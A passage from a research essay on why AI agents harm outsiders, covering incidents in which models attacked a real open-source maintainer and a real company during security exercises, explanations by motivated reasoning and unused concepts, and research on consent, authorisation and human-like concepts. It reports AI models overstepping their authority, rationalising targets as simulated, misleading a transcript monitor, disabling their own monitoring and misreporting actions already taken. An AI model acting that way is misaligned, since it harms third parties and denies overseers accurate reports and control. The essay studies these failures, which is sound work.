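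Two details make the result slightly less striking. Even the edited summary contained a ranked list of next steps in the attack, so the model's notes contradicted themselves. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Neither detail explains why the model called the attack harmful when it answered questions about the same notes.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently continued attacks that they said, when asked, would harm a real person. These were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. When researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

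The chains of thought suggest that models often didn't consider whether the attack would harm real people or systems. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about this.

There is also some evidence that Mythos 5 recognised real consequences during the original incident without being asked. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the model's reasoning about GitHub, the website that hosts the project: "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine". The model continued the attack. The remark doesn't prove that Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as a real person, because it could have accepted that the website was real and still thought that the maintainer's account belonged to a bot.

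### A hundred other exercises

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main obstacle identified in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
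|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't find a way to carry out the attack, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

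The models' suspicions about the exercises can also bias the rates in either direction. A model that realises its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It is unclear how much of the difference would remain on the real internet, though the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

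A model that suspects its *alignment* is being tested may instead behave unusually well. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of such a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement after Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

### When aims distort representations

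A wrong representation usually comes first and leads to the harmful action. In the example of the thousand plans, the machine's interest in a plan did not affect how the classifier labelled it. Motivated reasoning reverses this order. If the easiest way for a model to finish its task would harm someone, its motivation to finish makes it more likely to classify the victim as unreal. The concept then fails most often on the plans where its failure most helps the model finish the task.

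Such a concept could pass an ordinary test, in which researchers show a model evidence but give it no task to finish. Neither answer is then more convenient, so the model may classify the evidence correctly. Copies of Mythos 5 did roughly this when they judged the evidence from the incident in isolation.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for motivated reasoning in the arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. In the most common one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI or a planted character because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Some arguments were circular, such as the claim that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a real stranger, so this stranger couldn't be real. In a few answers, the model cited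 the date as a sign of a simulation because it was in 2026.

Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is partly to be expected, because the maintainer was real, so models had good arguments for that conclusion and only bad ones against it. The comparison between models is more informative, because Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models. If the cause were a general lack of ability, the weaker models should have done worse.

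Better evidence comes from how the answers changed over time. In the runs with all 16 edits, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated, and the more invalid arguments it used. Another model reviewed what each run had turned up since the summary. It found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for one in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore became more confident that the maintainer was simulated while the new evidence mostly suggested otherwise.

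Anthropic found the same pattern in the PyPI incident. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to the malicious upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By its 250th action the figure was about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package.

The answers also depended on who would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers it was told would stay private. When it admitted a small chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%.

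The drift could have a simpler cause than a desire to finish. Language models tend to continue text in the same manner, so a transcript that has called the internet a simulation dozens of times is likely to do so again, whatever the model's goal. Anthropic found a strong effect of this general kind in Mythos 5, which stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This tendency may well explain why the belief persisted and grew, but it doesn't explain why the model first reached the conclusion that allowed the attack.

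Whatever their cause, the arguments also misled a monitor, a second model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the PyPI incident with access to the chain of thought, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about half when researchers hid the reasoning and showed it the actions and their results.

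### Looking for doubt inside the network

If Mythos 5 had a hidden representation of its targets as real, its written reasoning would be misleading and an honest error would be much less likely. Anthropic looked for this representation with two interpretability tools. The *template lens* measures how closely a pattern of activity resembles the patterns that typically precede a given word. *Natural language autoencoders* produce a paragraph describing what a pattern of activity seems to represent.

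The template lens detected patterns linked to words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The written text expressed no such doubts. The other tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the reasoning called it simulated.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, and they are open to innocent interpretations. The autoencoders' descriptions can contain made-up details. One description referred to a "real" payment page loading, which might only mean that the page worked. In 4% of Mythos 5's answers that denied any harm, the autoencoders repeatedly described the model as rationalising, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was openly writing an argument for continuing, so these phrases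 may just summarise the text. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

In the research model's transcript, the tools found a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. They found no hidden doubts in the rest of its reasoning. This fits the other evidence that its mistake was more honest than Mythos 5's, but it is weak evidence because the tools are so unreliable.

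### Teaching a model to accept failure

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions depend partly on what would help them complete a task. They had no access to the training data, but Anthropic did, and it found mild biased reasoning in a few per cent of training episodes, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut was technically within the rules. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late. If training had consistently rewarded this habit, the rate should have risen. Anthropic isn't sure how closely these mild cases are related to the severe one, so the decline is evidence against the suspicion but doesn't refute it.

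A decision about Mythos 5's training provides more direct evidence. Anthropic had built exercises to teach models to respect boundaries. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. It released the version without them, which its employees found more usable, and now regards leaving them out as a mistake.

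Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a larger set of these exercises. In 12 simulated scenarios, another model scored each version's reasoning for bias from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 for the midpoint copy, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained with the larger set.

Exercises that reward accepting failure don't teach a model to tell a real person from a simulated one. If they reduced the bias, they most likely did so by weakening the model's drive to finish no matter what, and with it the need for a convenient belief. That would support motivated reasoning over an honest error as the explanation. But the additional exercises were diverse, and Anthropic didn't report the effect of each kind separately. A model that gives up sooner also has less to justify, so its reasoning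 might look less biased even if it weighs evidence no better.

### How the three explanations fit together

An honest error best explains the research model's initial conclusion, since the model investigated, found contradictory evidence and stopped when it recognised its mistake. It can also explain why Mythos 5 answered "simulated" in every run when AISI instructed models to investigate the maintainer and report whether that person was real. The other models said "real" most of the time. Mythos 5 may simply have been wrong, since it made the same mistake even when its only task was to find the truth. But an honest error doesn't explain why Mythos 5 acted no differently when given evidence that its target was real, or why its answers changed when it thought they were private.

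Motivated reasoning and an unused concept are compatible explanations, and in Mythos 5 they may be two stages of the same failure. If someone had asked when it began the attack, it would probably have said that real people could be harmed, but it seldom considered this in its own reasoning. After many turns of attacking, an honest answer would have meant abandoning the work, and by then it usually denied that anyone was real. In both investigations it acknowledged harm before it denied that anyone was real, which supports this account.

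In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In about three quarters of those, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the others, it accepted that the computer systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while describing both as real. These beliefs were partly correct, since the environment really was simulated. A sceptic could say that Mythos 5 was willing to harm outsiders, that the failure lay entirely in its values, and that talk of simulations only accompanied the behaviour. But a model wholly indifferent to real people would have no need to deny that they were real, so the pattern suggests that Mythos 5 had some aversion to harming real people, which it could escape by reclassifying them.

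If so, correcting a single classification won't achieve much. Anthropic reran the research model's deliberation with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. In every run, the model correctly concluded that its targets were real and left them alone, then began to look for other targets that might still be simulated.

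## What do models mistake for consent or permission?

Claude Mythos 5 usually described the people it attacked as simulated. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. A system can therefore recognize that people are real and still wrong them because it misjudges what they have agreed to.

*Consent* makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. Without it, a medical examination can be an assault, and a visit can be a trespass. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, describe this as a change in rights and duties. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the right not to be cut, and the surgeon no longer has a duty not to cut them. The operation may still be a bad idea, but it doesn't violate that right.

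A "yes" has this effect only if the person has the *capacity* to make the decision, which a young child or a very drunk adult lacks. They also need enough information about what they are agreeing to, and nobody may have coerced them. How much information is enough is partly a value judgement. Similarly, under English law on sexual offences, people consent if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice (Withey, 2021, *Sexual offences The Law*). Consent also has a *scope*, so agreeing to surgery on a knee doesn't permit the surgeon to operate on the hip.

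Permission to act on someone's behalf also has a scope. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of that scope on the law of agency, under which an agent must stay within the task delegated by the *principal*, the person it acts for. Going further is a breach even if it does no damage. A principal also can't give permission that only somebody else can give, so a user can let an agent delete the user's own files but not a stranger's.

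### Silence, access and good guesses

The hospital agent took an unanswered message as a yes. Coding agents constantly have to interpret silence because, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, users rarely list what is off limits. In one of its examples, three of four agents destroyed an old configuration file without the user's approval. A user who asks for a tidy folder expects some deletions, but may not have mentioned a particular file because it never occurred to them that an agent would touch it.

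An agent can also mistake access for authorisation. A cleaner may have keys to every office in a building without being free to read the papers on the desks. In traditional software, access and authorisation often coincide, because a system's access controls define what each user is allowed to do. But language-model agents receive their tasks in ordinary language and often have access to much more than the task covers.

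A model can mistake permission for one act as permission for another. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply. Most cases are less serious. *OverAct* (2026) reports that when agents exceed a request, they mostly look up extra information closely related to it and seldom use unrelated tools.

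The hardest mistake to correct may be treating predicted consent as actual consent. Zhang and colleagues describe Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which of her emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes some promotional messages. Emily loses nothing important, and she might well have agreed if the agent had asked. Doctors treat unconscious patients on a similar guess because those patients can't answer, but Emily could have. The agent may have understood her preferences perfectly and been wrong only in thinking that this entitled it to act on them. The decision would still be hers even if the agent could guess her preferences more accurately.

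### What ordinary people count as consent

People don't apply the philosophers' conditions consistently either. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers gave 364 people short stories about someone who agrees to surgery, to sex or to a police search. In the medical story, a doctor offers Marvin an operation on his ankle. In one version, Marvin is capable of weighing the decision and does so carefully. In another, he is equally capable but agrees without thinking about it. In the last, he is incapable of weighing it.

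Participants were less likely to accept Marvin's consent as valid when he lacked the capacity to decide. When he had the capacity but didn't use it, they accepted his consent as readily as when he had thought the decision through. A second study found the same even when the decision was irrational and didn't reflect what the person really wanted. Many philosophical accounts also require the decision itself to be informed, rational or in keeping with the person's values.

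Ordinary judgements about deception differ even more from the usual theory. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) found that people often consider an agreement consensual even when one party lied to get it. In one story, a customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points and plans to give it to charity. The clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. Participants thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented *more* when the clerk lied about points, which is the opposite of what legal doctrine would suggest.

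Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, put the same stories to eight language models, which answered in the roles of 202 fictional people. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered, people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered, models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Whether the customer consented, people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
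| Whether the customer consented, models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Seven of the eight models reproduced the odd human pattern on consent, but all of them rated consent much lower than people did. Arbel speculates that safety training made them cautious about the subject. This strictness may not be general, because in another of Arbel's experiments, about a fee hidden in the fine print of a contract, about half the models rated consent as laypeople did and the rest rated it as people with legal training did.

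These results make a lax idea of consent a less likely explanation for why agents overstep. But the models date from 2025, and they judged whether a deceived customer had really agreed, while agents more often have to notice that nobody has agreed.

### Mistaken belief in English law

English law has given two answers to whether a mistaken belief in consent excuses the person who holds it. The first came from the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in the rape case DPP v Morgan (1975). Morgan, a member of the Royal Air Force, invited three junior servicemen to have sex with his wife and told them that if she resisted, she would be pretending. The four men dragged her from her bed and raped her as she struggled and screamed. The court had to decide whether a man who believes that a woman consents needs reasonable grounds for his belief.

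The judges held, by three to two, that a man who honestly believes a woman consents does not commit rape. *The Necessary Intent in Rape* sets out Lord Hailsham's reasoning that rape requires an intention to have intercourse without consent, and that a man with that belief has no such intention. Hailsham added that going ahead without caring whether the woman consents is equivalent to intending to do so without her consent. He also said that the less reasonable a belief is, the more reason a jury has to doubt that the defendant held it.

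The new rule didn't help the men in the case. The jury had believed Morgan's wife, so all five judges thought there was no real chance the men had believed she was consenting, and they upheld the convictions. But a man named Cogan soon went free under the rule because he had honestly believed, from what a woman's husband had told him, that she consented. Lord Simon, who dissented in Morgan, had warned that a victim would hardly feel vindicated if her attacker went unpunished because of an unreasonable belief.

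The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* now requires a defendant's belief that the other person consented to be reasonable. A court must judge this from all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out.

Hailsham's rule closely resembles Christiano's definition of intent alignment, because both depend on what someone is trying to do given what they believe. On that approach, a false belief about consent is a failure of competence. Under the 2003 act, an honestly mistaken man is still responsible if he had no reasonable basis for his belief, even though he lacked the intention Hailsham described.

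One justification for this is that a careless belief can reflect what someone values. *Reckless and Inconsiderate Rape* locates the fault in a culpable disregard for the woman's wishes, which may take the form of a mistaken belief. *Rape, recklessness and sexist ideology* (2021) argues that a belief can be morally unreasonable even if it fits a man's evidence. For example, a man might have learned from everyone around him that women say no when they mean yes. Reasoning more carefully from the same evidence might not correct his belief, so a test of reasonableness based only on his evidence could excuse him.

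### A company with almost the same name

In a security exercise, Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. It took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. The model downloaded user records, read chat histories and deleted an account. The same business was mistaken for the fictional one in three other runs of the exercise.

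Anthropic questioned the model at different points in the attack. In 89% of its answers the model said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it was authorised to access the system. Otherwise it was unsure. Its main reasons were that it could reach the company from the exercise's network and that the names matched. These reasons are weak but not absurd, because the instructions stated that the model had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it could attack.

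The researchers then reran parts of the attack with added clues. The table shows how often the model acted against the company:

| Added clue | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass its security |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
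| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made little difference, as expected of a model that already accepted this. Evidence about permission sharply reduced the attacks. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have had a working concept of authorisation, which affected its actions once the subject came up.

In its reasoning, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. But when researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The question was leading, since the researchers also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. Still, the model reached the right answer without new facts about the company, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain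 its mistake.

The model's own estimates also gave it reason to check. When researchers asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. A 25% chance of attacking an unrelated company is far too high to delete an account without checking first.

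Neither English rule applies to software, but the two would lead to different judgments of a person in this position. Under Morgan, an honest belief that they had permission would count in their favour, unless a jury decided that they didn't care whether they had it. Under a rule like the one in the 2003 act, what they did to find out would also matter, and Opus 4.7 did almost nothing to find out.

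An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made a similar mistake in January 2026. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a configuration error stopped it from doing so. It then found an outside organisation's machine that it could access, decided that the organisation was part of the exercise, and took control of the machine with a password it found in a file. The model tried to give up eight times in all, and it had no working way to stop when it assumed it had permission.

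### How often agents exceed their authority

These incidents happened in exercises in which a model was told to attack. To study more ordinary work, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and developed them into 286 simulated tasks. In each task, the agent can take certain actions that the user has not authorised, but it can also finish the job without them.

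Four models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model, how much it reasoned and the software that connected it to its tools. Setups that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their authority. More reasoning made little difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high. It should have helped more if the agents had simply read their instructions too hastily.

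Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorised action was directly harmful in one version and not in the other. Agents took the unauthorised action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Aversion to harm apparently did little to stop agents from exceeding their authority.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The simulated user refused any unauthorised action an agent proposed, so asking could prevent a mistake. But the researchers didn't assign agents to ask, and agents may have asked more often when the limits of their permission were easier to see.

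Such rates also depend on what researchers count as overstepping. *OverAct* distinguishes what a user literally asked for, what the user would want and what workplace rules allow. An agent that looks up one extra document may exceed the literal request but still do what the user would want and the rules allow. Such a lookup is much weaker evidence of a misapplied concept than deleting someone's emails.

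*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) provides some evidence that misunderstanding their authority isn't the only reason agents exceed it. Its agents worked on shared systems that let them do more than their users had delegated. They took unauthorised actions only when these were listed among their options. A competitive goal led them to take such actions, and stating the payoff made them do so more often. A payoff isn't evidence of permission, so stating it shouldn't affect an agent that is merely mistaken about its authority. However, an agent might interpret a listed option with a stated reward as an offer. Some newer models declined, but not reliably, and not because the action was unauthorised.

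According to *The Agent Knew* (2026), agents that have crossed a boundary often then ask for permission as if they had not yet acted. If the user refuses, they report that they couldn't complete the action, although it has already succeeded. They may have lost track of what they had done, but asking suggests that they could recognise that the action needed permission.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

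Models sometimes overstep simply because they forget a restriction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. An agent that forgets a restriction may still understand permission, and in this case making the models more competent was enough to improve their behaviour.

OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. That improvement on coding tasks evidently didn't carry over to the hundred simulated security exercises described earlier, where Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol, though it often recognised that the exercises were fabricated.

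## Would more human-like concepts prevent these failures?

Opus 4.7 seemed to have an adequate concept of permission but hardly ever used it. The hospital agent, by contrast, has odd concepts. Few human administrators think that only bodily injury is harm, or that a man without a name isn't a person. An obvious remedy is to give the agent concepts more like ours.

### Agreeing on concepts before values

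In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values. In one of their examples, from child psychology, young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child who both want to divide the juice fairly may still disagree about who got more.

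The examples involving machines are more serious. Facebook's software labelled a video of Black men as "primates". A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, something its software had no concept of. An image classifier learned to label pictures with snow in the background "wolf", an error that would have gone unnoticed until someone showed it a dog in the snow.

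Using the right words is weak evidence of having the right concepts. Rane and colleagues support this with a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", and nothing the linguist observes will rule that out. Rane and colleagues also worry that training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers changes the chatbots' behaviour but may not give them human-like concepts. They recommend connecting words to images, sounds and touch, and building machines that can clear up misunderstandings in conversation.

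The Uber and wolf classifier examples support the argument well, as does the same group's earlier model of Alice and the bakery. It is less clear that a machine can always learn concepts before values. If harm is a thick concept, a machine can't fully learn it without learning what people consider bad for someone, so it would have to learn the concept and the evaluation together.

### What happens when the machine learns something new

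In *Concept Safety* (2015), the AI safety writer Kaj Sotala suggested that machines might arrive at human-like concepts without much help. If there is one best way to organise the data for a given task, brains and machines might both find it. Some programs trained only to tell valid sentences from invalid ones give each word a position in a space with many dimensions. The step from "man" to "woman" in that space also leads from "king" to "queen", though nobody programmed that relationship. In a discussion with a reader, Sotala acknowledged that the argument assumes the same organisation is best for brain cells and computer chips, and that evolution came close to finding it.

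But a machine that starts with our concepts might not keep them. In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), Sotala imagines creatures who live on a flat surface and are forbidden to enter part of it. They then discover that the world also has height, and their rule doesn't settle whether they may pass over the forbidden area. The invention of the aeroplane raised a real version of this problem, because courts and legislators had to decide how far up a landowner's property extended. An AI ordered to stay in a box might face a similar problem if it learned quantum mechanics, in which location is no longer a simple idea.

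Sotala proposes that the AI should extend its old concepts in whatever way best serves its existing values. For example, pilots didn't need permission from every landowner they flew over, because aeroplanes flying high enough did landowners no harm and requiring permission would have made flying very difficult. Similarly, a physicist who learns that location is ill-defined still doesn't jump out of a sixth-floor window, because falling would hurt as much as before.

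This is a plausible account of what people do, and it resembles how American law redefined death after the invention of the ventilator. As a safety measure, though, it relies on the AI already having good values. Sotala had no rigorous version of the proposal, and agreed with a reader that choosing the right initial values was a key problem. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has worked on a similar problem under the name *concept extrapolation*, which he discussed on the podcast AXRP in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

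### Learning which actions are bad

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a machine learns values better if it represents the world as people do. They started with a mathematical argument. Suppose a machine knows the scores of two actions, y₁ and y₂, and considers a new action equally similar to both. Under some simplifying assumptions, it will predict this score for the new action:

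predicted score = s_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s_old)

Here s_new is the similarity between the new action and each known one, and s_old is the similarity between the two known actions.

Suppose the hospital agent has learned that two bodily injuries each score −3, where 0 is neutral, and that their similarity to each other is 0.5. If it assigns causing dread a similarity of 0.75 to each injury, it predicts a score of 0.75 × (−6) / 1.5 = −3, as bad as the injuries. If it assigns a similarity of 0.25, it predicts −1, and if it assigns 0, it predicts 0. In that last case, the agent would treat dread as harmless, even though it had learned the scores of the injuries perfectly.

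For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. They asked 200 people to rate how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 to score the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and compassion. They also got similarity ratings from 20 language models, including simple ones that only turn text into lists of numbers.

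A small learning program then used one model's similarity ratings, which it couldn't change, to learn people's scores. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received a score for it. In a second phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. The researchers counted a choice as bad if people had scored the action below 50.

Models whose similarity ratings were closer to people's did better on the new actions. For morality, closeness to people's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average score and −0.69 with the number of bad choices. Models with more human-like ratings might also be better in other ways, so Wynn and colleagues gradually mixed the human ratings into each model's own. Every model's performance improved.

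The results were less clear while the programs were still learning. For four of the ten qualities, programs with more human-like ratings made slightly *more* bad choices. According to Wynn and colleagues, these choices scored just below 50, and the same programs made far fewer severely bad ones.

The researchers also compared the human ratings with a deliberately useless measure, which treats two actions as similar if their descriptions are about the same length. By this measure, stealing a quarter is much like wearing a scary costume to a costume party. The table shows the average number of bad choices per 1,000 among the new actions:

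| Quality | Human similarity ratings | Similarity in length |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 430 |
| Morality | 18 | 438 |
| Loyalty | 266 | 641 |
| Compassion | 410 | 562 |

The human ratings were always better, but they helped much less with compassion than with fairness. The program made only 57 uncompassionate choices while learning, so it usually had a better option. A machine whose similarity judgements exactly match people's can still fail to generalise one of their values.

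The experiment probably overstates how far representations and values can be separated. When people rate how similar two actions are, they may partly compare how bad the actions are, so their ratings may already contain some of the values the program had to learn. The program always pursued the score it received, and every description stated the morally relevant facts in a sentence. The results therefore can't show whether human-like concepts would help a model that doesn't check whether its target is a real person. When nine chat models did a version of the task, most averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for human-like representations to improve their performance.

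### How closely do current models match us?

Researchers often compare concepts by showing people or models three objects and asking which is the odd one out. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the largest collection of human answers, 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a comparison by Du and colleagues, who found that two early models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, organised objects much as people did. The models' representations also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places.

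Other comparisons also find substantial similarity. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), all 15 models tested had internal patterns that significantly matched people's brain responses to concepts. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 75 models with people on the odd-one-out task. Some standard ability tests tracked the similarity better than others, but none fully explained it, so a high score doesn't guarantee human-like concepts.

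Most of this evidence concerns objects, which may be easier than persons or harm. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) studied a wider range of features in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*. They had 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Chinese words on ten features, such as space, causality and emotion. They used the ratings to predict how closely 22 listeners' brain activity followed that of a storyteller. The larger models were generally more like people. The biggest remaining differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness, which seem to be the features most needed for a concept of a person, or of a harm like dread.

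These models are old, and they rated each word without any context. A difference in ratings also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. Still, the larger models matched human ratings significantly better than the smaller ones on all ten features except animacy and emotion.

Two 2026 studies looked for moral concepts inside language models and reached apparently opposite conclusions. Both used moral foundations theory, which *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* describes as the view that human moral judgement draws on a few innate foundations, such as care as opposed to harm. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* compared the typical internal patterns for each virtue and its opposite vice in 23 models. It measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and −1 for exact opposites.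 Sanctity and degradation were clearly opposed in every model, averaging −0.75. But care and harm averaged 0.31, and their patterns overlapped in 18 of the models.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that models separate moral concepts much as people do, and that they learn this from ordinary text before any safety training. A difference in method may explain the disagreement. This study measured activity along moral axes derived from short stories, which should pick out whatever distinguishes virtue from vice. Comparing whole patterns of activity also captures what virtue and vice have in common. Bandaging a wound and inflicting one both involve bodies, pain and a vulnerable person, so a model could represent them similarly and still distinguish them morally. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that models confuse care with harm, though it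 suggests the moral difference is a smaller part of how they represent such situations than one might expect.

### Safe behaviour without human concepts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about this problem shortly before joining Anthropic, doubts that a safe AI needs human-like concepts. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce powerful AIs with strange drives, with catastrophic results.

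Carlsmith agrees with them that if an AI reshapes the world to maximise some long-term outcome, even a slight flaw in its idea of that outcome could make the result worthless to us. But Carlsmith thinks we should build AIs that follow instructions and reject *rogue* actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI would use its concepts mainly to rule actions out. This is more like recognising cats in photographs than like creating the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers can make mistakes that no person would make and still be reliable enough to use.

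Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty". The two concepts agree on every case in training but differ in some others. The second AI is still safe if the concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. People's ideas of honesty differ in far-fetched cases too, and this doesn't usually make us distrust each other.

The hospital agent could be safe in the same way. If it counted anything warm that occupied a bed as a person, the man without a name would get his scan, even though nobody thinks of persons like that. The agent would go wrong only where its concept and ours differ, such as for a patient with severe hypothermia.

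An agent is likely to meet more such cases if it looks for them. In the example of the thousand plans, the classifier only ruled plans out, as Carlsmith recommends, but a search for the best remaining plan still usually led to a harmful one. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. For example, an AI that won't lie may look for a way to seize power without technically lying. Human-like concepts don't obviously solve this problem, since people also find loopholes in rules they understand.

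Carlsmith's argument also works better for seizing power than for everyday harm. An AI may rarely get a chance to seize power, and developers can try to remove many of those chances. A hospital agent makes decisions all day that could harm someone, so its concept of harm has to match ours in many more cases. Carlsmith concedes that strange concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such concepts in AIs smarter than people.

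Human-like concepts also aren't enough for safety. Carlsmith points out that an AI could have exactly our concept of a paperclip and want nothing except paperclips.

### Do perpetrators think their victims are human?

People have human concepts, and they have enslaved and massacred each other throughout history. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the perpetrators fail to see their victims as human.

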